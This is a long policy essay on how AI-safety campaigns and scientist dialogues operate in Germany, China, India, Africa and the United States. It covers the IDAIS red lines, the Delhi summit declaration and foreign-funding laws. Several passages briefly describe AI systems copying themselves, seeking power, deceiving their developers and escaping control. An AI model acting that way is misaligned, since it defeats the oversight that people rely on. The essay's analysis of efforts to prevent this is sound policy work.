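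The organisers cite the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons to show that a treaty is possible. Smaller powers negotiated both bans, although the largest military powers refused to join. The landmine treaty could still do good without those powers because each country that joined gave up its own mines. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain. The two countries' 2024 agreement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons is a better precedent, but it did not require either government to give up something it badly wanted, as a treaty on frontier AI would.

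### From the global text to 152 German professors

The simplest way for a national group to use a global statement is to sign it and tell its followers why. In *Global Call for Red Lines*, AI Safety Türkiye explained why it signed mostly by repeating the organisers' arguments, including that treaties on nuclear and biological weapons show that cooperation is possible. PauseAI's German chapter went further and got 152 professors to back its own public statement, which calls on the German government to support red lines.

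The global call urges every government to reach an agreement, so each can wait for the others. The German statement asks one government for a much smaller step that it can take alone. A minister could support red lines in one speech without saying which ones. It is unclear whether the professors named any specific red lines or repeated the 2026 deadline.

PauseAI Germany itself wants more than this. On its home page, *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern* ("We can still prevent the loss of control over AI"), the chapter links to an "AI summit appeal", which is probably the professors' statement, but proposes an international agreement to stop superintelligent AI until people can build it safely. In January 2026 it entered a similar demand in the German parliament's lobbying register. Despite the entry's mild title about "safe and controllable development", *Internationales Abkommen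 für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), the chapter demands a ban under international law, with an authority like the IAEA to approve training runs.

The ban would end on the same two conditions as in the Superintelligence Statement, scientific consensus and public support. The chapter added the international law and the authority, which is reasonable because lobbying requires a more specific proposal than a petition does. But its home page also displays the Superintelligence Statement and the figure of 130,000 signatories. A visitor could easily conclude that all the signatories support a treaty, although at least one of them, Bannon, has not signed a call for one.

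Professors' priorities may differ from campaigners'. In September 2023 a group of leading AI professors in Germany met in Aachen and unanimously adopted the Alexander von Humboldt-Stiftung's *Sieben Empfehlungen zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI) an die Deutsche Bundesregierung* (2023). Their first recommendation was funding for AI research in Germany, and their second was technological independence. The comparison suggests that PauseAI's chapter contributed something by choosing the subject and asking professors to sign. It doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the Aachen group was made up of different people and wrote before the recent alarm.

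PauseAI says the German statement appeared in a newsletter of the weekly *Die Zeit* and in various online publications, and was mentioned several times on national radio, which is respectable coverage for a volunteer group. PauseAI Global's petition for the Delhi summit, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, has collected 3,889 signatures. It also draws on scientists' authority by quoting a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings that include Chinese researchers. German editors are probably more interested in the German statement because it is backed by 152 German professors.

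PauseAI reports no response from the German government. At the Delhi summit, BMDS, the federal ministry for digital affairs, agreed on a joint declaration with India. Both governments promised to shape AI responsibly and safely, and to help small companies and start-ups bring it to market faster. The declaration shows the ministry's priorities but does not answer the professors.

The German government can ignore an open letter, but it has to answer formal questions from parliament. In July 2025, it answered questions from the far-right AfD about AI systems that act on their own (Bundesregierung's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025)). PauseAI's German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of parliament. If one of them asked in writing whether the government supports red lines, the professors would at least get a reply on the record.

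### Who gets to sign

One objection to global statements is that they mostly represent eminent people from a few rich countries. The Red Lines organisers review each signature and accept only prominent people and organisations. Of the 65 people featured on the call's front page, including its two lead organisers, about two dozen work in the United States and about as many are European. Four work in China, three come from Africa, three come from Latin America, and none are based in India. The first ten signatories listed on the Superintelligence Statement are all from the United States, Britain or Canada, although the tens of thousands of others may come from a wider range of countries.

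Some of the signatories seem to recognise the problem themselves. Seven of those 65, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, also signed *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration by The Elders, a group of former leaders. The Elders and their co-signatories ask for "a more inclusive global dialogue" and want AI safety to cover social, political and economic effects. But only 16 people signed the declaration, nearly all of them former leaders, officials or professors.

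Eminent signatories are useful in diplomacy. Ahmet Üzümcü, who signed the Red Lines call, once ran the organisation that verifies the destruction of chemical weapons, and a foreign ministry has more reason to listen to him than to a thousand unknown signatories. The organisers' argument also depends more on what states have in common than on who signs. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, said that if nations can't agree on what to do with AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do" (holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025)).

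The organisers have not answered the objection directly, but they can point to their outreach. Brazil and India sent representatives to their workshops, and the organisations that signed include some from Bangladesh, Gambia, Nepal and Vietnam. The workshops took place in the United States, Britain, Singapore, India and France, with none in Africa or Latin America. The smaller groups could decide whether to sign, but there is no evidence that they helped write the text.

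## China: working through scientists where street campaigning is closed

A treaty on frontier AI would need China's agreement, but PauseAI has no chapter in China and ControlAI has no staff there. In June 2026 PauseAI wrote that it had not yet built an organised presence in Asia. It said it was making contacts there and would focus on starting new chapters if donors funded them.

China's law on overseas NGOs, in force since 2017, would make it very hard to open a PauseAI chapter there. A foreign non-profit can have an office in mainland China only if an approved Chinese body agrees to supervise it and the police register it. Without an office, it can run a temporary activity with a Chinese partner. Either way, it may not recruit members, raise money in the mainland, or fund or join political activities, which are most of what a chapter does. Chinese volunteers could try to found their own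 group, but the rules bar registered associations from opening regional branches, and a licence from a Dutch foundation would mark the group as foreign.

People in China protest, usually over unpaid wages, land or unfinished flats, but organisers need police permission and almost never get it. During the 2008 Olympics, Beijing set aside three parks for protests, and the state news agency Xinhua reported 77 applications, none of which led to a protest. A march asking the government to give up a strategic technology, timed to match one in London, would probably be far more dangerous than a protest over wages. ControlAI's method wouldn't work in China either, because it depends on legislators who can publicly oppose their own government.

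Chinese scientists have more room. They can meet foreign colleagues, advise ministries and warn in public that people may lose control of AI.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

These scientists meet mainly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the non-profit Safe AI Forum organises. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yao and Zhang are both at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu. Later dialogues took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

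The method, as described in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, has changed little:

1. A few dozen scientists and governance experts spend several days together and discuss technical risks and possible regulation.
2. They turn the discussion into a short statement, sign it in their own names and publish it in English and Chinese.
3. They present it to policymakers, and in China also to company executives.

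In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists finished their statement on the first day and showed it to senior Chinese officials on the second. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by FAR.AI, a research group whose head signed the statement. The account doesn't name the officials, and their private enthusiasm doesn't commit the government to anything.

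The Beijing text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the best known. Silicon UK quoted its warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" and its comparison with Cold War efforts to avoid nuclear war. The scientists proposed that no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
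- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines

Most of these rules limit what developers may build as well as how people may use it. The scientists did not call for a pause, but a strict reading of the rules could require one, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. The first rule is as ambiguous as the similar example in the Global Call for AI Red Lines. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human approval, so a company might comply by having an employee click a button.

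About two dozen people signed in Beijing, roughly half of them based in China. They included the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, three other leading Chinese developers, signed any of the first four statements.

The dialogues have since moved towards dangers that governments find easier to oppose. At the London meeting in 2026, the scientists concentrated on cyberattacks and biological weapons. They warned that people with minimal technical skill would get some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They mentioned loss of control as one of the broader challenges ahead. Criminals and terrorists are a more promising subject for diplomacy because Washington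 and Beijing can both act against them without restricting their own laboratories much. The shift is also a version of Merry's resonance dilemma, because an agreement on hackers could leave the race to superintelligence unaffected.

### Concordia AI

The dialogues last a few days, but Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, works on the same subject all year. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, told the 2024 AI summit in Seoul that governments should take precautions and urgently seek agreement on red lines. He signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai a year later.

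In China, the organisation is called Anyuan AI and works with developers and researchers. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks nobody should accept. Unlike a foreign petition, it gives a Chinese company something to use in its own testing.

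Concordia AI publishes an English newsletter on AI safety in China for foreign readers. Its *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference, held every year in Shanghai, reported that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself. Few foreign campaigners would have found this warning on their own. But because the newsletter focuses on safety, someone who read nothing else might overestimate how much the subject occupies Chinese officials. When the researcher Samm Sacks visited the 2026 conference, many of the visitors in the exhibition hall were looking at humanoid robots.

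Concordia is a translator in Merry's sense, and it works in both directions. It needs Chinese institutions to find it useful and foreigners to find it candid. Tse's request for red lines suits both audiences better than a call for a pause would.

### "Loss of control" in two texts

In September 2025, two months after the Shanghai dialogue, Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its Chinese title uses the ambiguous word *anquan*. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern in the framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the party's usual concern with online content.

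| | IDAIS statement, Shanghai, July 2025 | Framework 2.0, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the danger arises | Now, with early signs in existing systems | In the future |
| What might happen | AI deceives its developers and escapes their control | AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control |
| Main response | Safety checks by developers, and red lines that an international body helps to verify | Technical and management measures by developers, service providers and users in China |
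| Legal force | None | None by itself, though it guides Chinese standards |

The scientists in Shanghai wrote that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts", a claim that a laboratory could test. The framework describes a possible future, including AI self-awareness. IDAIS's red lines don't mention self-awareness, and an AI system wouldn't need it to escape control.

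The two texts also have different purposes. China Daily (2025) summarised an official commentary by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who said the framework protects national security, social stability and "the long-term survival of humanity". An IDAIS signatory would put the third aim first. Chinese officials also use "controllable" (*kekong*) in several senses. In *Forum*, a collection of comments from Stanford University's DigiChina project, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (*shikong*) is closer to what IDAIS means.

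### Influence or shared language

IDAIS has a plausible route to Chinese policymakers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Wang works, helped host the 2025 dialogue, and two of the signatories came from a research institute under China's industry ministry. Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied how China created its counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, and concluded that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems while taking different forms in each.

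The most familiar Chinese phrase, "under human control", is poor evidence that the dialogues influenced official language, though. An official expert committee used it in a set of ethical norms for AI in September 2021, two years before the first dialogue. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee, later signed several IDAIS statements, so Chinese official language and the dialogues may have influenced each other.

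The warnings about AI that copies itself and seeks power are better evidence. They appeared in the framework's first version in September 2024, six months after the Beijing dialogue. But researchers had published similar warnings for years, and the drafters could have read those instead. A commentator quoted by China Daily said that version 2.0 responds to international ideas, but his examples were "trustworthy AI" and "AI for good", which are much vaguer than anything IDAIS proposed.

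Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in July 2026, which Arcesati calls his first known mention of it as a risk specific to AI. She doubts that this shows concern about the problem as AI safety researchers understand it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers another explanation in the same collection. Lu says Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while China's models lagged. Now that those models are near the frontier, Lu argues, China needs to address other countries' worries if it wants to lead.

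The similarity in language is well documented, but influence by IDAIS is only plausible, because nobody has published a draft, memo or official's account that connects it to any of these texts. If a Chinese rule stopped a company from releasing a model because the model could copy itself, that would show the language had practical effect, but Lu says China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

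### Can scientists stand in for civil society?

Most of IDAIS's Chinese signatories work for public universities, state-backed laboratories or government institutes, and one of the most prominent, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. They can advise the government but can't campaign against it. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* shows how Yao presents the subject at home. He warned that AI might become hard to control, but he put the warning in terms a city government would welcome, saying that good governance would let people enjoy better lives and praising Shanghai as a centre for that work.

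None of the five IDAIS red lines covers mass surveillance, though the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines include it among their examples. This closeness could explain the omission, but the Western scientists may have left surveillance out only because IDAIS deals with catastrophic risks. The omission still matters to Chinese activists and members of persecuted minorities, because police cameras may be their worst experience of AI.

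Defenders can point to the Pugwash conferences, where Western scientists met Soviet colleagues who were also close to their state. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that such contacts helped change Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. He found that outsiders struggled to reach the leadership of a centralised state, but a leader they persuaded could act quickly. Western signatories of IDAIS statements aren't all independent either, since one works for Anthropic and another has advised xAI.

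This is a good defence of the dialogues as diplomacy, but they can't replace civil society, because somebody also has to complain when a government breaks a commitment. PauseAI UK could publicly accuse Google DeepMind of breaking a promise and get politicians to sign the letter. If Beijing agreed to a red line and a favoured Chinese company crossed it, Yao might object in private, but it's hard to see who in China could organise a public campaign. A treaty would need stronger inspections to make up for this.

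### The race argument, premise by premise

Foreign campaigners quote Chinese statements mainly to answer the race argument. As an argument against a pause, it has three premises:

1. China will not slow down.
2. A pause would therefore be one-sided.
3. Falling behind China is worse than the risk from AI itself.

Good evidence supports the first premise as a description of the present. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects tighter regulation but also vigorous competition, and notes that Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI. PauseAI itself mentions a reported $295 billion plan for Chinese data centres. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, collects more conciliatory remarks, including Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 warning about "reckless competition among countries".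 MIRI wants an international halt and chose the quotations to support one, and Chinese officials' willingness to talk does not mean they would agree to stop.

We can't tell from either set of evidence what China would do if the United States offered to stop too, because China's behaviour during a race is a poor guide to that. Its interests are mixed, since an agreement would remove the danger of an uncontrollable American system but might also preserve an American lead.

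The second premise is a misreading of PauseAI, which asks for a binding treaty and rejects a unilateral pause as a long-term answer. It is a fairer objection to a national law such as the one Sanders and Casar proposed, which would bind only companies within reach of American law unless other countries followed. A treaty could also become one-sided if a country cheated. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists at the Venice dialogue suggested making market access depend on compliance and asked for more research on verification, which implies that present methods aren't good enough. Large data centres are hard to hide, but Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, so counting the machines inside China would not be enough.

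The third premise depends mostly on how likely catastrophe is. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That is a serious consideration if people can control the most advanced systems. If they can't, the winner's own system may kill everyone, as Sobel argued in Britain. Two people who agree about everything China is doing could still reach opposite conclusions if one puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the other at 30%.

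The argument is strong against a pause by one country, because that country would give up its lead while the danger from its rival remained. It is much weaker against a verified agreement under which both countries would stop. It is still unclear whether such an agreement is possible, and the governments have only recently begun talks that could help settle this.

### The US–China AI dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, to mean AI in general, so a campaigner who told supporters that the two powers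 were negotiating about superintelligence would badly mislead them.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said one likely reason to use the incident channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, partly because China is close enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up.

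On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but the only source for it is one official's description in a television interview. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate November session that the two governments had announced.

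Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. Neither government has reported anything from the talks that would limit what its own companies may train.

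## India and Africa: AI risk where no frontier models are built

India and several African countries have AI developers, but none that builds frontier models. A campaigner in Delhi or Nairobi who calls for a pause is asking her government to stop work that isn't happening there. She has to turn her warning about AI into a request the government can act on, such as supporting a treaty, testing imported systems or preparing hospitals for an emergency.

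### How the summits changed the subject

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the fourth global AI summit and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Britain had called the first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. The 28 countries that signed its declaration, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. France replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the name of its 2025 summit, and India chose "Impact". India's agenda had seven themes, including access to AI resources, skills, scientific research and economic growth.

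The summits' shift away from safety seems to have begun in France, a rich country, rather than with poorer countries that preferred development. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* places the change at Delhi. But Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, see Delhi as a continuation of Paris, where governments had already turned from safety to innovation and national champions. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement supports their account, since it refused partly because the statement said too little about national security.

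### Who got in

The Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants, compared with over 1,000 in Paris and about 100 at Bletchley, and was the first that people could attend without an invitation. But the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies were there. The dates also clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, made both complaints on a panel that the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

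The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, mapped the summit's programme beforehand. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of the 793 public events, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%, according to The Federal's *India AI Impact Summit 2026, Delhi*. The remaining events, roughly 200, gave civil society groups plenty of chances to speak, but mostly to each other and to the public.

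What they asked for had little to do with extinction:

- IT for Change, an Indian group, held discussions on the political, economic and ecological conditions that any AI system should have to meet, which it called "non-negotiable structural baselines".
- More than 80 organisations and experts endorsed an open letter on human rights in AI governance, as Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* reports.
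- Members of the Global South Alliance wrote to the organisers to ask for more meaningful and diverse participation.

Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) criticised the expansion of mass surveillance and called engagement with civil society "woefully absent from the start". People who work on catastrophic risk met at side events such as AI Safety Connect. Twelve PauseAI chapters campaigned on the summit from abroad.

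### What the declaration says about catastrophe

The summit's declaration doesn't mention catastrophic risk. *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI* (Bhavsar, 2026) reproduces the full text, in which the words "risk" and "safety" never appear and "voluntary" appears ten times. The closest reference is a remark that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important. The declaration then recommends voluntary measures by industry and a shared collection of technical tools, which are optional to use.

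The declaration had 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The endorsers included China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris. Getting all three to sign was an achievement for India, though it was probably much easier because the text imposed no obligations.

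Only 11 African countries endorsed the summit's declaration, according to Nalwoga in *India AI Impact Summit*, an article for the African digital-rights organisation CIPESA. Two African heads of state attended, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Nalwoga suspects that the organisers consulted Africans too little or that the agenda didn't match their priorities. It seems at least as likely that the other governments didn't endorse the declaration because they weren't there, since a government has little reason to reject a text that commits it to nothing.

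### ILINA's threshold for a catastrophe

The ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, works on how advanced AI could affect Africa. One of its starting points is that companies define severe harm in amounts that suit rich countries. OpenAI's threshold, for example, is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) compares how a $200 billion disaster would affect Britain and Kenya. The loss would equal about 6% of a year's output in Britain, which could pay for the damage from reserves and borrowing, and about 150% in Kenya.

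They therefore propose an economic threshold of 5% of a country's GDP, which is about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy. A company that looks only for damage in the hundreds of billions could overlook a disaster that ruined either country. But 5% of American GDP is more than a trillion dollars, so a company that used only the new threshold would be laxer about the United States than it is now. It would make more sense to keep the fixed amount and add the percentage for smaller economies.

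Ireri and colleagues analyze how a disaster might happen by separating the hazard (the source of danger), the vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do harm) and the exposure (where the two meet). They illustrate this with the malaria eradication campaign that the World Health Organization began in 1955, using much the same methods everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where the disease was widespread and public health systems were weak. An African health official will probably find this comparison more familiar than one with nuclear weapons.

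Their main AI example is also about health. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the World Health Organization considers necessary. A model that is safe where trained staff can catch its mistakes may not be safe in such a clinic. The researchers also worry that someone could use AI in countries with armed conflict to mass-produce incitement tailored to local ethnic divisions, and that this incitement would reach people without internet access by radio or text message.

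The paper finds nothing specifically African about the risk of AI systems pursuing aims nobody intended. A model that learns to exploit a flaw in its training will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London". Unfamiliar languages and conditions might only reveal the flaw sooner.

ILINA's approach gives African officials a reason to care about frontier AI even if they don't believe in superintelligence. But Ireri and colleagues study how AI could magnify existing dangers, and say their method doesn't cover entirely new kinds of harm, which would include extinction by AI. They ask companies to test models under African conditions, and governments to write testing requirements into law and fund local researchers. All of these measures could be adopted while companies still trained larger models as fast as they liked, so ILINA's work is a good example of Merry's resonance dilemma.

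### Cape Town and Lagos

AI Safety South Africa, based in Cape Town, mainly trains researchers. On its fundraising page, *AI Safety South Africa*, the group says it aims to prepare people in southern Africa for AI risk, and asks how AI is developed, "by whom, and for whom". TimesLIVE's *Why Africa needs its own voice in global AI safety debate* (2025) says the group wants African businesses, regulators and communities to have a say before others make the decisions. Someone could support this request for participation without taking any view on extinction.

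The University of Cape Town, which helped run a research fellowship with the group, is more specific about local harms. The UCT AI Initiative's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* lists deepfakes that could disrupt elections, unreliable models in health care and job losses in outsourced office work. At the time, no African country had an AI safety institute. The university also leads the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, whose members include several of the ILINA paper's authors. *About the Hub* identifies women and girls as particular targets of fabricated images and disinformation.

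Anthonio Oladimeji, who leads AI Safety Nigeria, says talk of existential risk "lands poorly" with Nigerian officials because it sounds like someone else's problem. He says they understand immediately when the subject is economic sovereignty and the fear that Nigerian work and data will enrich San Francisco while Nigeria gets only the disruption. This is one person's impression, but it fits the survey in which Nigerians were the most hopeful about AI's effect on society. Oladimeji argues that officials who learn about AI for national reasons will also have more to contribute in international negotiations. That may be true of negotiations on testing standards, but an official who mainly wants Nigeria to get its share of the profits could just as well oppose a pause.

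### PauseAI in Kenya and Nigeria

In early 2026 PauseAI listed leaders for both countries on its website. The Kenyan group began in February 2025 and joined that month's international protest. Its director, Seth Momanyi, later sought money on a crowdfunding site to equip an office in Nairobi that a volunteer had donated. In Manifund's *Pause AI Kenya Hub* he says that he has raised more than €5,000 from volunteers and the wider PauseAI movement, and that he plans to translate campaign material into Swahili and hold workshops at universities.

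The appeal dates from about 2025, and it is unclear whether the office opened or the translations appeared. The Nigerian group has left even less trace, and no record of a protest, meeting or publication is easy to find. Both groups may still exist, since small volunteer groups often organise through private chats, but being named on a website is weak evidence that a chapter is active.

### A rich-country priority?

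Many critics say that extinction risk is a concern of rich countries and draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, makes a careful version of this argument. Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa, accepts that deception, biological attacks and loss of control deserve serious attention. But she objects that safety institutes test what a model can do in the laboratory, not what happens when a bank, a welfare office or a clinic uses it.

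Orembo's examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and welfare systems that allow no appeal. She also cites a UN scientific panel's finding that AI had mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still make that mistake. Orembo adds that most safety rules rely on working courts, data regulators and a strong press. In a country without these, nobody may be able to act on a company's report of its model's failings.

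Orembo calls such harms existential for the people affected because of their "slow violence". Ireri and colleagues exclude slow harms from their definition of severe AI risk. They would treat 1,000 deaths over a decade as a social effect of AI that needs other methods. African researchers therefore disagree about what AI safety should cover, and there is no single "African perspective" for foreign campaigners to adopt.

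Orembo shows convincingly that present-day harms in Africa get too little attention, but it is less clear that warnings about extinction are the cause. Hoes and Gilardi found that such warnings didn't reduce concern about present-day harms, although they tested only Americans and Britons. At the Delhi summit, governments left catastrophic risk out of their declaration and still didn't mention surveillance, discrimination or human rights, focusing instead on growth and access. Orembo's complaint also doesn't come only from poorer countries. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 signatories, including unions and human-rights groups, made a similar one to Britain's prime minister, as Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* recalls.

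Grants are a more plausible way for one concern to displace the other. Few people in Nairobi or Cape Town have the training to study AI systems, and a foundation that pays some of them to work on frontier models may draw them away from work on credit scoring. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

The reply to the criticism is that African countries would suffer in a catastrophe they had done nothing to cause and had no say in preventing. They might well suffer more than others, since a new pathogen made with AI, for example, would spread fastest where doctors and laboratories were scarce. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, which ILINA's Cecil Abungu co-wrote, therefore recommends that Africa build its own capacity to study and test AI, so that it can contribute to global rules.

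This reply shows that African governments have a stake in preventing catastrophe, but not that preventing it should be their priority. A ministry with three people working on AI might reasonably put them on problems it can solve by itself. The case for working on extinction risk is stronger where a government has some leverage. India can offer or restrict access to an enormous market. Kenya can't do much alone, but African states hold 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, and the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want a resolution there. A campaigner could ask Kenya to vote for one without asking it to divert resources from its clinics.

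Some officials already combine the two concerns. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, signed the declaration by The Elders. The declaration warns of potentially catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks as well as surveillance and discrimination, but it doesn't mention loss of control.

### Money, visas and languages

India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010 would stop most international campaigns from simply funding a local group. A non-profit must register with the Home Ministry, or get permission for a particular grant, before accepting a donation from abroad. To register, it must normally have existed for three years and spent a minimum amount on its work. Organisations "of a political nature" can't take foreign donations at all. The Supreme Court narrowed that category in 2020 to groups involved in party politics, but officials still have wide discretion.

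Parliament tightened the law the same year. Recipients can no longer pass foreign donations on to other organisations, and they may spend at most 20% on administration, down from 50%. Amnesty International stopped its work in India that September after the authorities froze its bank accounts. The government accused it of bringing in money illegally, which Amnesty denied.

PauseAI offers small grants to its national groups, but a new Indian chapter couldn't legally accept one without permission, and a registered charity couldn't pass the money on to it. Indian law exempts ordinary payments for goods and services, so an Indian research company can sell a report to a foreign client. A protest group has nothing to sell, so it would need Indian donors.

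The African groups can accept foreign money and depend on it heavily. Britain and Canada fund the African Hub, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes how AI Safety South Africa's fellowship relied on several foreign funders. There is no evidence that these donors dictated any conclusions, but donors can decide which subjects get studied.

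Testing models is expensive too, though perhaps less so than Ireri and colleagues suggest. They say a project using 50 million tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) at $10 per million could cost $6,000 a month. At that price the tokens would cost $500, so $6,000 looks more like a yearly bill for one model. Second-hand equipment for running a large model locally can cost $40,000 to $300,000. Ireri and colleagues recommend applying for grants of computing power from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which would leave researchers dependent on the companies whose models they were testing.

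The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027. Alanoca and Okolo point out that Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities and that many participants will need visas. A wealthy campaign can get to know the diplomats by sending the same people to every meeting, but a volunteer from Nairobi may be able to attend only one.

English is enough for talking to officials in Delhi, Nairobi or Abuja, but not for reaching most of the public. Hindi and Swahili, like French, German and Chinese, often use the same word for "safety" and "security". The Hindi word *suraksha* appears in the usual phrases for both "road safety" and "national security". In Swahili, *usalama* covers traffic safety and also appears in the name of the UN Security Council, so people could easily mistake a leaflet on *usalama wa AI* for a police message.

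## The United States: domestic protest and the charge of foreign influence

A campaign for a pause could fail without the United States, even if it won over Kenya, Australia and most of Europe. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so Congress and the president have more direct power over them than any other government does. International groups therefore need American allies, but a foreign connection can hurt those allies at home. In the boomerang pattern, allies abroad help activists put pressure on their own government. But the government can also use those foreign ties to discredit the activists, as Argentina's junta did when it dismissed reports by exiles and foreign organisations as an "anti-Argentine campaign". Many American officials describe AI as a contest with China, so they can easily accuse anyone who wants to slow it down of helping China.

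PauseAI's federation has no American chapter, and ControlAI works mainly in congressional offices. Other groups organised the street protests of autumn 2026.

### Three protests

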